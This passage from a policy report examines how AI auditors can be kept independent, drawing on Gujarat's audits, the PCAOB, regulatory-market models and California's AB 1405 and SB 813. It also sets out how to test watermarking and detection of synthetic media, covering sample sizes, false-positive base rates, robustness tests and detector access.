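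Legal liability for harm that a competent audit would have prevented gives auditors a reason to check more carefully and to refuse clients who withhold evidence. But a firm with $20 million can't pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, so liability above $20 million does little to deter it. Insurance could cover more, but an insurer might refuse such an uncertain risk or charge so much that auditors leave the market. Liability is better suited to failures that cause smaller losses and are easier to prove, such as signing a report on tests that the auditor never examined.

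A government could also employ the auditors itself, which would end their dependence on the client's fee. But a public body can lack staff, pay too little to attract specialists, or come under pressure from politicians friendly to the industry. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Recent events at the body that inspects American financial auditors suggest that political pressure is a serious risk.

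### Inspections of financial auditors

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress placed the auditors of American public companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body. The board decides which firms may register to audit public companies, re-examines some of their audits and can fine the firms. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, rather than having auditors assigned to them and paid from a pooled fund.

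Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2023 and in 39% in 2024. These figures probably exaggerate how common weak audits are, because the board chooses many of the audits because they are risky. PCAOB (2026) also explains in its report on the accounting firm KPMG that a deficiency in an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts contain a material misstatement. But an auditor who hasn't gathered enough evidence gives investors less assurance than they think they have.

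Results for the four largest firms then improved sharply. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of these firms' inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still 34% and 33% in 2025. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a PCAOB staff report that also found improvement across a broad range of firms that year.

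One explanation is that auditing improved, which inspections may have caused by exposing poor work. The other is that the inspectors became less strict. The board's chair was forced out in July 2025, and Ellis (2026) writes that over the following year the board's leadership was replaced and its budget cut under pressure from the Trump administration. Its financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

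CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation produced the four firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025. That calculation can't distinguish better audits from weaker inspections. The improvement began before the change of leadership, and inspectors still found problems in a third of the audits at two large firms, so they were still looking for them. But the published rates don't show how much of the fall to 8% came from better audits.

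An AI audit regulator would face the same difficulty. If it reported that deficiencies had fallen from 30% to 10%, the public would need to know whether it had changed its methods or standards. It could help by having a separate team re-inspect a few of the same audits each year using the old criteria.

### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious arrangement called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private organizations to achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulatory services from one of these organizations. The private regulators can have powers such as fining a company or demanding an audit, and they compete for clients by developing better or cheaper methods.

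The private regulators could compete on leniency instead. Credit-rating agencies, which investors and regulators relied on to judge risky debts, overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–08. The government therefore has to license the private regulators and keep checking whether they achieve the outcomes.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, built a mathematical model of how the government should pay such regulators. A regulator chooses to be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs more but gives it a better chance of detecting unsafe development. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. The important case is when companies behave safely under a thorough regulator and unsafely under a lax one.

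In the model, paying the regulator a bounty for every unsafe company it catches fails. When the regulator is thorough, companies behave, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its extra costs. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies go back to taking risks.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays the regulator for every company it oversees, but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct. A thorough regulator whose clients behave keeps the payment, and a lax regulator whose clients misbehave usually loses it. Being thorough is more profitable when

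g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where g is the government's payment for each company, r_l is the profit of a lax regulator without that payment, r_h is the profit of a thorough one, and p_l is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. In words, the payment must exceed the extra cost of being thorough, and it must exceed it by more if lax regulators sometimes get lucky.

The condition follows from comparing the two incomes. A thorough regulator with safe clients earns r_h + g. A lax one with unsafe clients earns r_l + p_l²g, because the model has two competing companies and the regulator keeps the payment g only if it catches both, which has probability p_l². Suppose being thorough costs $1 million more per company. If a lax regulator never catches anyone, the payment must be more than $1 million. If it catches each unsafe company half the time, p_l² is 0.25, and the payment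 must be more than $1 million divided by 0.75, or about $1.33 million.

Bova and colleagues also simulated regulators and companies that gradually copy whoever is doing best. Hardly any regulators stayed thorough with bounties, but many, though not all, did with vigilant incentives in the cases where society would benefit from more caution. However, larger payments and stricter detection also made companies cautious when the risks were low enough that society would have preferred faster progress.

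This is a model, not evidence about real regulators. It matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the problem that ruined Gujarat's audits, which was that companies could shop for a lenient auditor. If companies could do that here, thorough regulators would lose clients as well as paying for better tests. If that raised the difference in profit between lenient and thorough regulators from $1 million to $5 million, the government would have to pay more than $5 million per company for the same effect. The scheme also works only if somebody else discovers what the regulator missed, so it needs repeat checks or another independent source of evidence.

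The FRONTIER Act creates a version of this incentive, because an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. The future profits from the licence would correspond to g. However, the threat would be weak if such failures were rarely discovered.

### California's register of auditors

California adopted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

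AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The bill defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model or system "that are necessary for compliance with state law" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

An earlier version covered only audits that a state statute required. California had no such requirement for AI, so it would initially have covered nothing. The final wording is much broader. If OpenAI hired a firm to check whether it was following its safety framework, as SB 53 requires it to, the firm would have to register. A firm hired to check the watermarking system OpenAI uses to comply with the AI Transparency Act would probably have to register too. But a laboratory that only measured whether a model could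 help make a biological weapon probably wouldn't be conducting a covered audit, because it would be testing the model's abilities and not the company's controls.

The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", so a university researcher who tests a public detector for a study probably doesn't need to register. But the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", so the agency should explicitly exempt independent research. The law also doesn't affect audits required by other laws that become operative before it does, which may exempt audits under the Illinois act.

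Registration identifies auditors but doesn't test whether they are any good. A firm must supply its certifications, a description of its services and an account of its methods, with trade secrets redacted if it wishes. The agency doesn't have to judge any of these before issuing a registration number. The register must state that registration isn't an endorsement, but the law also requires auditors to display their number in advertisements, where some readers may mistake it for one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people. A register that made weak auditors look credible would be an example.

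The rules on moving between auditor and client became weaker during the bill's passage. An early version barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators then also barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months.

The final law keeps only part of each ban. A person conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but may accept one the day after it ends. The ban on assigning people who worked for the client in the past 12 months covers only those who had a material role in what the firm is auditing. Six months after leaving a developer, its former head of biological testing couldn't help audit those tests, but a former member of its sales team could.

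The second change is reasonable, because the sales employee is unlikely to be checking their own work. The first is more worrying. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason to be friendly even without openly seeking one. However, the earlier ban applied to an "AI auditor", which could mean the firm, so it might not have stopped individual employees from moving to the developer. The final text also adds a clear rule against auditing one's own work and bars relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. A reasonable fee from the client doesn't by itself count as such a relationship.

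An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The agency learns of violations mainly from complaints, which anyone can submit online. Auditors must not punish employees who report violations. But a lenient audit pleases both the auditor and the client, and outsiders rarely see enough to complain. Regular inspections of audit records, which firms must keep for ten years, would be a much better way to catch lenient audits, but the law doesn't require them.

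Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by complying with their own profession's standards, so they don't have to follow two similar sets of rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

### Designating independent verification organizations

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria and application requirements for IVOs. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have qualified staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of their clients' control. Applicants must submit the tests and methods they plan to use.

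This is closer to a licence than AB 1405's register is, because the agency judges competence and can withdraw the designation. But it isn't a full licence, since other auditors can still do the same work. The client may also choose and pay the IVO, provided the fee is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result.

It's unclear why a developer would choose a strict IVO over an ordinary auditor. California law doesn't require one, and legislators dropped a plan to give certified companies some legal protection. A developer might still want the designation's prestige, or a large customer might insist on it. If the state later required audits, it would at least have a tested list of organizations.

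The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It has to consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence, which could include missing an obvious danger. The agency could create something like the vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model by stating explicitly that missing an obvious danger counts as such conduct, and by re-examining a sample of each IVO's work. IVOs must report annually on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to show whether their assessments were right.

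### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

A September 2026 proposal comes much closer to the Gujarat reform. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then have no reason to please a developer in the hope of being rehired.

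Garcia and Siegel Singh would rather have private auditors under oversight than have an agency do the audits, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. That is a fair reason for caution about public auditors, but it also applies to the clearinghouse. A president who could pressure an agency to drop an audit could also pressure a clearinghouse to accredit weak auditors or assign them to favoured companies. Choosing auditors at random from qualified firms without conflicts of interest would make such favours harder than letting officials choose.

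The main weakness is that developers could choose whether to pay the fees. A careful developer might join to gain credibility, but one with something to hide could stay out and hire its own auditor. Plants in Gujarat, by contrast, had to accept the auditor assigned to them. A voluntary clearinghouse would need to offer a strong incentive to join, such as government contracts open only to members.

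| Remedy | AB 1405 | SB 813 | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | Yes, as criteria for IVOs | Yes, mainly through neutral assignment |
| Registration | Yes, from 2029 | No separate register | Accreditation instead |
| Test of competence | No | Yes, but IVO status is optional | Yes |
| Outsider assigns the auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Pooled funding | No | No | Yes, from opt-in fees |
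| Repeat checks on a sample | No | No | Not among its four recommendations |
| Mandatory rotation | No | No | Not among its four recommendations |
| Consequence for a bad auditor | Removal from the register | Loss of designation | Direct government oversight |
| Public body does the audits | No | No | No |

The gap in the row on repeat checks is the easiest to fix. California's agency can adopt regulations under AB 1405, and the clearinghouse's oversight of audit firms could include inspections. Assigning auditors and pooling funding would require bigger changes, because companies would no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

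Pooled funding could also start without a federal clearinghouse. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a shared fund under independent management, which could ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. To qualify, assessors would need a record of adversarial testing and good security. According to the plan, funding alone isn't enough. If developers could stop contributing whenever they disliked the results, assessors would depend on the goodwill of the industry as a whole, although any single company would find it harder to punish them.

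Anthropic has supported parts of this approach. In June 2026 it called on governments to explore licensing evaluators and to arrange public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. Its leaked draft bill was considerably weaker on both points.

### Too few qualified auditors

All these designs assume that there are enough auditors to register, license or assign. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups were opposing AB 1405 and had an interest in making audits sound premature. However, the US National Telecommunications and Information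 Administration had also found a gap, and its *Ecosystem Requirements* recommended investing more in training.

The shortage of auditors partly sustains itself. Few people will start an auditing firm while nobody has to buy audits, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few firms. The California committee lists several bills, including SB 53, that legislators passed after removing a requirement for independent audits. Illinois has begun to break this cycle by requiring audits from 2028.

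Strict independence rules can make the shortage of auditors worse at first. Many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer, and a 12-month ban on auditing a former employer keeps some of them out. It is better to restrict them narrowly, so that a former OpenAI employee can audit Google but not OpenAI. Rotation should probably wait until there are more audit firms. Random assignment is possible with only a few firms if each developer has at least two qualified auditors without a conflict of interest.

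Repeat checks use scarce experts efficiently, because a small team can discourage careless work in many audits by rechecking part of each. But they will come too late for the first contracts. Under the White House Accord, six companies must hire an external auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026, a year before California's deadline for IVO criteria and two years before its register has to open. By the time the register opens, some of those auditors may have worked for the same developer for two years, and legislators may find it harder to stop companies from choosing their own auditors once they are used to doing so.

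## Testing whether synthetic media is marked and detectable

To test a provider's marking, an auditor mainly needs customer accounts, a detector and carefully chosen files. The EU and Californian laws set no numerical threshold for passing, so the result depends heavily on how the auditor designs the test.

### Choosing what to test

The auditor first lists every route through which the company releases generated media. These include the website, the phone apps, features inside other products, older models still on offer, and the programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software use the model. The company may add marks at a different point in each route, so marking can work on one route and fail on another.

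The auditor then draws a separate sample for each route and medium, because an overall detection rate can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose a provider's app makes 90% of its pictures and its API makes the other 10%. If the detector finds the mark in 99% of the app's pictures but only half of the API's, the overall rate is still 94%. An auditor who tested only the app would report 99%.

Within each sample, the requests should vary as much as customers' requests do. For text, the EU code calls for tests across different lengths, subjects and expected uses (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026, *Watermarking*). A text watermark works by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. If a user asks for the opening of a national anthem, the model has almost no choice of words, so it cannot embed the mark. A test that used only long, free-form stories would therefore make the watermark look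 better than it is.

The auditor should write this plan down before generating any media. The auditor should also use ordinary customer accounts that the provider can't recognise as the auditor's, because the provider could otherwise mark those files more carefully than other customers' files.

### Checking the marks and changing the files

For each download, the auditor checks the visible label, the metadata and the watermark separately. The auditor can check the label by eye, but a valid signature isn't enough to show that the metadata is accurate. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026) points out that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify that the signed statements are true. It also lets a signature count as valid when the certificate behind it, which ties the signing key to a company, has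 expired or been revoked. The auditor should therefore check the certificate and compare the record with what actually happened, including whether it gives the right model and states that the tool was an AI system.

An auditor needs the provider's detector to find a watermark. Some detectors, including OpenAI's, search for both metadata and a watermark, so a positive result on the original file may not show whether the watermark works. The auditor can check this by also testing a copy without metadata.

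Next, the auditor should alter copies of each file in the ways that ordinary users do. For pictures, these are compressing, cropping, resizing, taking a screenshot, and uploading to each major social network and downloading again. For audio, they include re-encoding and adding background noise, and for text, light editing and translation. The auditor should apply one change at a time, so that the cause of any failure is clear, and then test a few common combinations. The plan must also specify the strength of each change, because "cropping" could mean trimming an edge or discarding two-thirds of the picture.

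Specialists need to test separately whether the mark survives deliberate attacks. They can publish how often it survived but give the details of the attacks only to the provider and the regulator, since a public account of a successful attack would help people repeat it.

An update can break the marking and make a good result out of date. The auditor should therefore rerun a smaller version of the test after each new model or major change to an app or detector. Keeping the old files also lets the auditor check whether a new detector can still read old marks.

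### Testing the detector itself

A test should run the detector on the provider's marked files, synthetic files from other companies, and human-made files. The last two groups are needed to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm.

The auditor has to know for certain where the human-made files came from. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images as made or edited with AI, although the politicians who shared them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. But a politician may not know whether an assistant retouched a photograph with an AI tool, so pictures the auditor has taken with an ordinary camera are better evidence.

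A fault can also arise between the detector and the person using it. In July 2026 Google directed most people checking a file to its Gemini chatbot, which passed the file to a SynthID detector. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes an experiment by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, in which Schenk opened four chats and uploaded one real and one AI-generated file to each, varying which came first. In every chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second, which produced both false alarms and misses. Google had fixed the problem by 16 July. An auditor who always tested the marked files first, or started a new chat for each file, might have missed the fault.

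Auditors should also submit some files more than once. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters asked Gemini three times about a picture posted by the White House of an arrested activist in tears. Gemini first answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, then that the picture was an authentic photograph, without mentioning SynthID, and finally that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google couldn't reproduce the first answer. The reporters had other evidence that the picture was altered, but only Google could check the watermark, so they couldn't determine which reading of it was wrong.

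Google opened a separate detection website to everyone on 7 October 2026. Using the website removes the chatbot as a source of error. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also recognises media from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. However, users must sign in, which could help Google recognise an auditor.

### How many files are enough

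A detector that finds the mark in all 20 test files could still have a true detection rate well below 100%. A detector with a true rate of r finds all n marks with probability r^n. The lowest plausible rate, taken as the one that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time, is therefore 0.05^(1/n). For 20 files this is about 86%, which means missing about one file in seven.

Statisticians call this figure a one-sided 95% lower bound. Ruling out lower rates takes many more files:

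| Detection rate the auditor wants to show | Files needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the detector misses one file, the auditor needs 473 files instead of 299 to show a detection rate of at least 99%. The auditor must choose the sample size and the number of allowed misses before testing, because an auditor who keeps adding files until the result looks good will eventually pass many detectors that should fail.

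These figures also assume that the files are independent. If an auditor makes 299 pictures from one prompt, and the watermark happens to work well on that kind of picture, the test provides much less evidence than 299 independent files would.

A thorough test requires many checks. To show a 99% detection rate for three image products, using the original and five changed versions of each picture, an auditor needs 897 pictures and 5,382 detector checks. At one minute per check, that would take about 90 hours by hand, so auditors need a detector that software can operate.

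Auditors can use the same arithmetic to avoid accusing providers unfairly. Suppose a law required a detection rate of 95% and an auditor found 93 of 100 marks. A detector that exactly met the standard would find 93 or fewer about 23% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of a violation. It would find 90 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a result that low would justify a larger test or a formal investigation.

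### When a positive result is probably right

A detector that performs well in tests can still give misleading results. Suppose a detector finds 95% of marked files (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked files (its false-positive rate). A newspaper uses it on 10,000 files, of which 5% are synthetic and carry the mark. The detector correctly flags 475 of the 500 marked files and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 others, so about 83% of its 570 positive results are right.

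If only 0.5% of the files were marked, 32% of the positive results would be right. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the level Gowal and colleagues used when comparing watermark systems, raises the figure in the original example from 83% to 98%. But to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, an auditor needs to test 2,995 human-made files with no false alarms, ten times as many files as are needed to show a 99% detection rate.

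People trust the best detectors most, so the mistakes those detectors make can do the most damage, according to The Decoder's report on Microsoft's study of media authentication.

False alarms matter less when the question is about a large collection as a whole. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes using watermarks mainly for such questions, for example how much of the material on a platform is synthetic. The detector flagged 5.7% of the files in the newspaper's collection. A researcher who knows the error rates can recover the true figure of 5% by calculating (5.7% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), but still can't tell which 95 of the flagged files are false alarms.

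Some detectors may not give a definite answer. Delbianco and colleagues recommend three results for text: watermark supported, not supported and inconclusive. They also set separate limits on how often a detector may wrongly attribute a text to a provider and how often it may wrongly clear a marked one. Allowing an inconclusive result is fairer to a student accused of cheating than forcing a yes or no, but the auditor has to count the inconclusive results. If a detector finds 60 of 100 marked texts, wrongly clears five and calls 35 inconclusive, 92% of its definite answers are right, but it has identified only 60% of the texts.

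### The August 2026 test of thirteen companies

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organization WITNESS published the first broad test of providers' own detectors on 12 August 2026, ten days after the EU and Californian duties began. They selected thirteen companies whose products appeared to exceed California's threshold of one million monthly users. The list included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney, and companies that specialize in synthetic speech, music or video avatars. It left out Anthropic, which doesn't generate realistic images or video.

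Indicator and WITNESS reported 243 tests. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the thirteen companies, and only one of the other six had a detector that identified every image made by its own AI.

The seven missing detectors are strong grounds for an investigation in California, because the duty to offer one applied immediately. But they don't prove a violation, because Indicator used outside estimates of web traffic, and a court would need to know how many people actually used each product. A company might also offer detection inside another product, as Google did in Gemini before opening its website. In the EU, systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply, so a missing detector for an older system wasn't yet a violation there. Repeating the same test now would provide much stronger evidence.

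The imperfect detectors are weaker evidence, because both laws require only what is technically feasible. The one detector that made no mistakes may show that better results were feasible, as long as it was tested on similar images with similar changes. But if Indicator and WITNESS divided the 243 tests evenly among the six detectors, each was tested only about 40 times. A perfect score on 40 files shows only that the true success rate is at least 93%, so even that detector might miss one image in fifteen.

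Detector tests also leave compliance with much of each law unchecked. They can't show whether a provider's metadata includes every required detail, or whether the provider revokes the licence of a business customer that removes the marks.

Detectors accept different types and sizes of file, and these limits are worth auditing. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, noted in a comparison from about September 2026 that OpenAI's tool checked images and audio but not video, while Meta's accepted videos of up to 50 megabytes and TikTok's accepted videos of up to 100. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a framework for judging detection tools, includes criteria such as whether people can understand the result and whether the tool is fair and accessible. A detector that works only on small files, or gives a score without explaining it, could pass a laboratory test and still be of little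 use to a local journalist.

### How well marks survive ordinary changes

Developers generally report high robustness figures for their products. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists a reported figure above 99% for SynthID-Image after common edits. Some products have performed less well in outside tests.

In July 2026, Reuters reporters made 40 pictures with Meta's new Muse Image model and checked them with Meta's preview detector (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*). The detector verified all 40 originals, but only 18 (45%) after the reporters cropped them to between a third and half of their original size. With a sample of 40, the true verification rate for such crops was probably between 30% and 60%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

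That reply is partly reasonable, but Meta had stated on its website that the tool could identify its images even if people cropped them. The test shows that this isn't always true. It doesn't show how well the watermark survives smaller crops, and it can't be used to rank Meta below Google, because the survey's figure for SynthID-Image comes from different images and edits.

Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, want the Commission to fund public datasets and benchmarks so that techniques can be compared fairly, using the same files and the same changes to them. Their study for the Commission found that no single audio technique met all four of the EU's legal tests. Audio watermarks still had problems with robustness and with working across companies. Fritz similarly found no complete solution for images and video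 in every context. Both studies support the EU code's requirement for several layers of marking, but they review the technology and don't measure whether any provider complies.

Text is the hardest case. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared the available methods with the same four legal tests and found none that passed them all. Nemecek and colleagues ran a very small experiment with SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, on an openly available Google model. The detector recognised four of five original passages but none of the ten versions that another AI model had paraphrased or summarised. This result is consistent with a true detection rate of up to 26%, and the researchers used a research toolkit, not Google's live service. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about text watermarks but does not establish how well Google's product works.

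Delbianco and colleagues explain why even modest editing does so much harm. In many text watermarks, the signal at each token (a word or part of a word) depends on that token and on the h tokens before it. If an editor replaces a random share δ of the tokens, the signal survives at a given position only if none of those h + 1 tokens has changed. The surviving share is

ρ = (1 − δ)^(h+1)

SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding tokens to watermark each token. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens, the share of positions that survive, ρ, is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The detector can't distinguish these from the damaged positions, which dilute the signal. To reach the same confidence, it needs 1/ρ² times as much text, or about 2.9 times. If 200 tokens were enough before editing, the detector would now need about 570.

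The EU code requires a watermark in passages longer than 200 tokens. In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, passages of about that length could be too short to show definitely whether they were watermarked after ordinary editing. A provider could therefore mark every passage the code covers and still be unable to identify many of them later. The formula assumes random replacements of single tokens, but real editors tend to rewrite whole phrases, so auditors should also test with real edits.

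### Labels on social networks

Most people never use a detector. They rely on social networks to label synthetic pictures, so auditors also need to check whether a provider's marks lead to those labels.

Indicator has twice tested whether social networks label AI-generated content. For the first audit, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The networks correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Even Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

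For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the network and the device used for the upload.

Many of these failures happened because companies used different kinds of metadata. Meta's tool used a standard photo-metadata field to record that a file was AI-generated, while Google and OpenAI used Content Credentials. According to IPTC, Instagram apparently read only the photo field and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both but didn't recognise Google's version of Content Credentials. Testing each provider alone might have found every file properly marked, even though the label didn't appear.

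Results had improved somewhat by the summer. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All the files carried standard provenance signals, and the platforms labelled 61% of the files. The platforms also often stripped the signals after upload.

The same researchers collected 10,722 posts by members of the public, using keywords related to AI and to risks such as election interference. Experts examined 500 of them. The network had labeled only 33% of those they identified as deepfakes, and the deepfakes had reached a median of 160,000 views. Some deepfakes had probably come from tools that add no marks, or had lost their marks before upload. The experts may also have misjudged some posts, because they had no record of how the posts were made. Controlled uploads avoid this uncertainty, but samples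 of public posts are closer to what people see.

To assign responsibility, an auditor should check each file at three points: after downloading it from the AI tool, after uploading it to the network, and when the network displays it. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures carry a readable mark when downloaded, 60 still carry it after being uploaded, and the network labels 50. The provider is responsible for the first five failures, and the network for most of the rest, unless the provider's marks were too weak to survive normal processing.

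Missing labels on a social network don't by themselves prove a violation of EU law, because Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't bind platforms and the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels only as one way to reduce risks. In California, missing labels would be more serious from January 2027, when large platforms' own duties begin.

### What outside tests miss

A provider that supplies both the watermark and the detector has a lot of control over the test. It can change the threshold at which the detector reports a mark, or the detector could recognise unmarked pictures by matching them to the company's log. Outsiders would see a correct answer in either case. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls this a "trust asymmetry", because auditors and regulators typically can't operate the watermark extractor. The law doesn't remove this asymmetry, since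 Article 50 requires neither a shared test protocol nor a detector outside the provider's control, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out.

Outsiders also can't sample a product they don't know about. If a provider has twelve routes and the auditor finds nine, the auditor can't assess the other three, even if the nine pass every test. Those three might include a private service for an advertising agency. The auditor needs the provider's list of products, and should compare it with billing or computing records in case it is incomplete.

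Logs are similarly difficult to check. An auditor could generate 50 pictures and later ask the provider to find them in its log. If the provider finds only 40, the log is incomplete. If it finds all 50, this shows that the log works for those accounts and dates, but not that it covers business customers or that nobody has deleted older entries. Checking the whole log would mean looking at other people's pictures, so the auditor would need strict privacy rules as well as access.

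### Giving outsiders access to detectors

Letting everyone run the detector would allow independent checks, but it can also make marks easier to remove or forge. Forgery may be at least as harmful as removal, because a forged mark could discredit a real photograph of a war crime.

*DHMark (2026)* distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. Public detection lets anyone look for the mark, but the information they need may also let them create it. Under public verifiability, anyone can check the evidence but only the provider can create it. Signed metadata is already publicly verifiable, and researchers are trying to make watermarks so too.

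One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) uses an ordinary watermark detector as a quick first check, then a zero-knowledge proof to confirm that the provider embedded the mark. A forger might fool the detector but shouldn't be able to produce the proof. Ko and Kim tested the system on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it resisted several kinds of attack. It hasn't been used on billions of images, and a provider would presumably have to pay to create a proof for each one.

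*DHMark* describes another scheme, PVMark, which keeps the detector's key secret but uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the provider ran the detector correctly. With such a proof, The Intercept's reporters could have seen which of the three answers came from the detector. The proof shows only that the provider applied its own rule, not that the rule is a good one or that the provider marks every product. A valid mark in a text also doesn't prove that the whole text came from the AI, because somebody could have added a paragraph.

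Controlled access is less ambitious and could start sooner. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that auditors submit files and receive results without seeing the key or the watermarking code. The provider could limit the number of queries or supply the detector as a sealed software package to run on the auditor's premises. Query limits protect the watermark, but they can spoil the test by slowing it down. At 100 files a day, the 5,382 checks in the earlier example would take 54 days, during which the provider might update its product. A sealed package avoids this delay, but the auditor must guard it, since an attacker with a stolen copy could query the detector without limit.

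*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage from a leaked detection key. Each key works only on outputs with certain attributes, so a laboratory hired to check one product might receive a key for that product alone. This also stops the laboratory from using the watermark to profile the provider's other users. However, marked files outside the key's scope look exactly like unmarked ones, so a laboratory that finds no mark can't tell whether the provider failed to add one or supplied the wrong key.

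Providers could make any of these arrangements more trustworthy by publishing a hash of the detector's code and threshold before the test. Afterwards, the auditor can confirm that the tested version matches the hash, so the provider can't quietly relax the threshold for the test and tighten it again later. Publishing the hash is easy and reveals nothing about the key, but the auditor still has to check that the public detector is the same version.

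## Auditing safety measures from inside the company

Anyone with a customer account can test a watermark. But to check whether a company follows its safety framework, an auditor needs dated test results, decision records and access to models the public can't use, all of which only the company can provide.

In a hypothetical audit, a developer's framework promises, "We will not deploy any model until someone has reviewed its biological-risk tests." The auditor must find out whether the developer kept this promise throughout 2028.

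### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

The main terms of the promise are ambiguous. "Model" might mean only new products, not updates to old ones. "Deploy" might not cover models that only employees use. The tests could be a handful of textbook questions, and "someone" could be the manager who wants to launch the product.

The auditor and the developer therefore agree on a narrower version of the promise before looking at any evidence. For every model version that anyone outside its training team could use in 2028, a biologist who hadn't worked on the model must have signed a written review of the full test results before the first use. The developer must also have run the tests on that version, not on an earlier one. A single unreviewed deployment would now show that the developer broke its promise. If the developer says it never meant the promise to cover internal use, the auditor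 should record this in the report, because most readers would have assumed that internal use was covered.

Even this version doesn't establish that the tests were good. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

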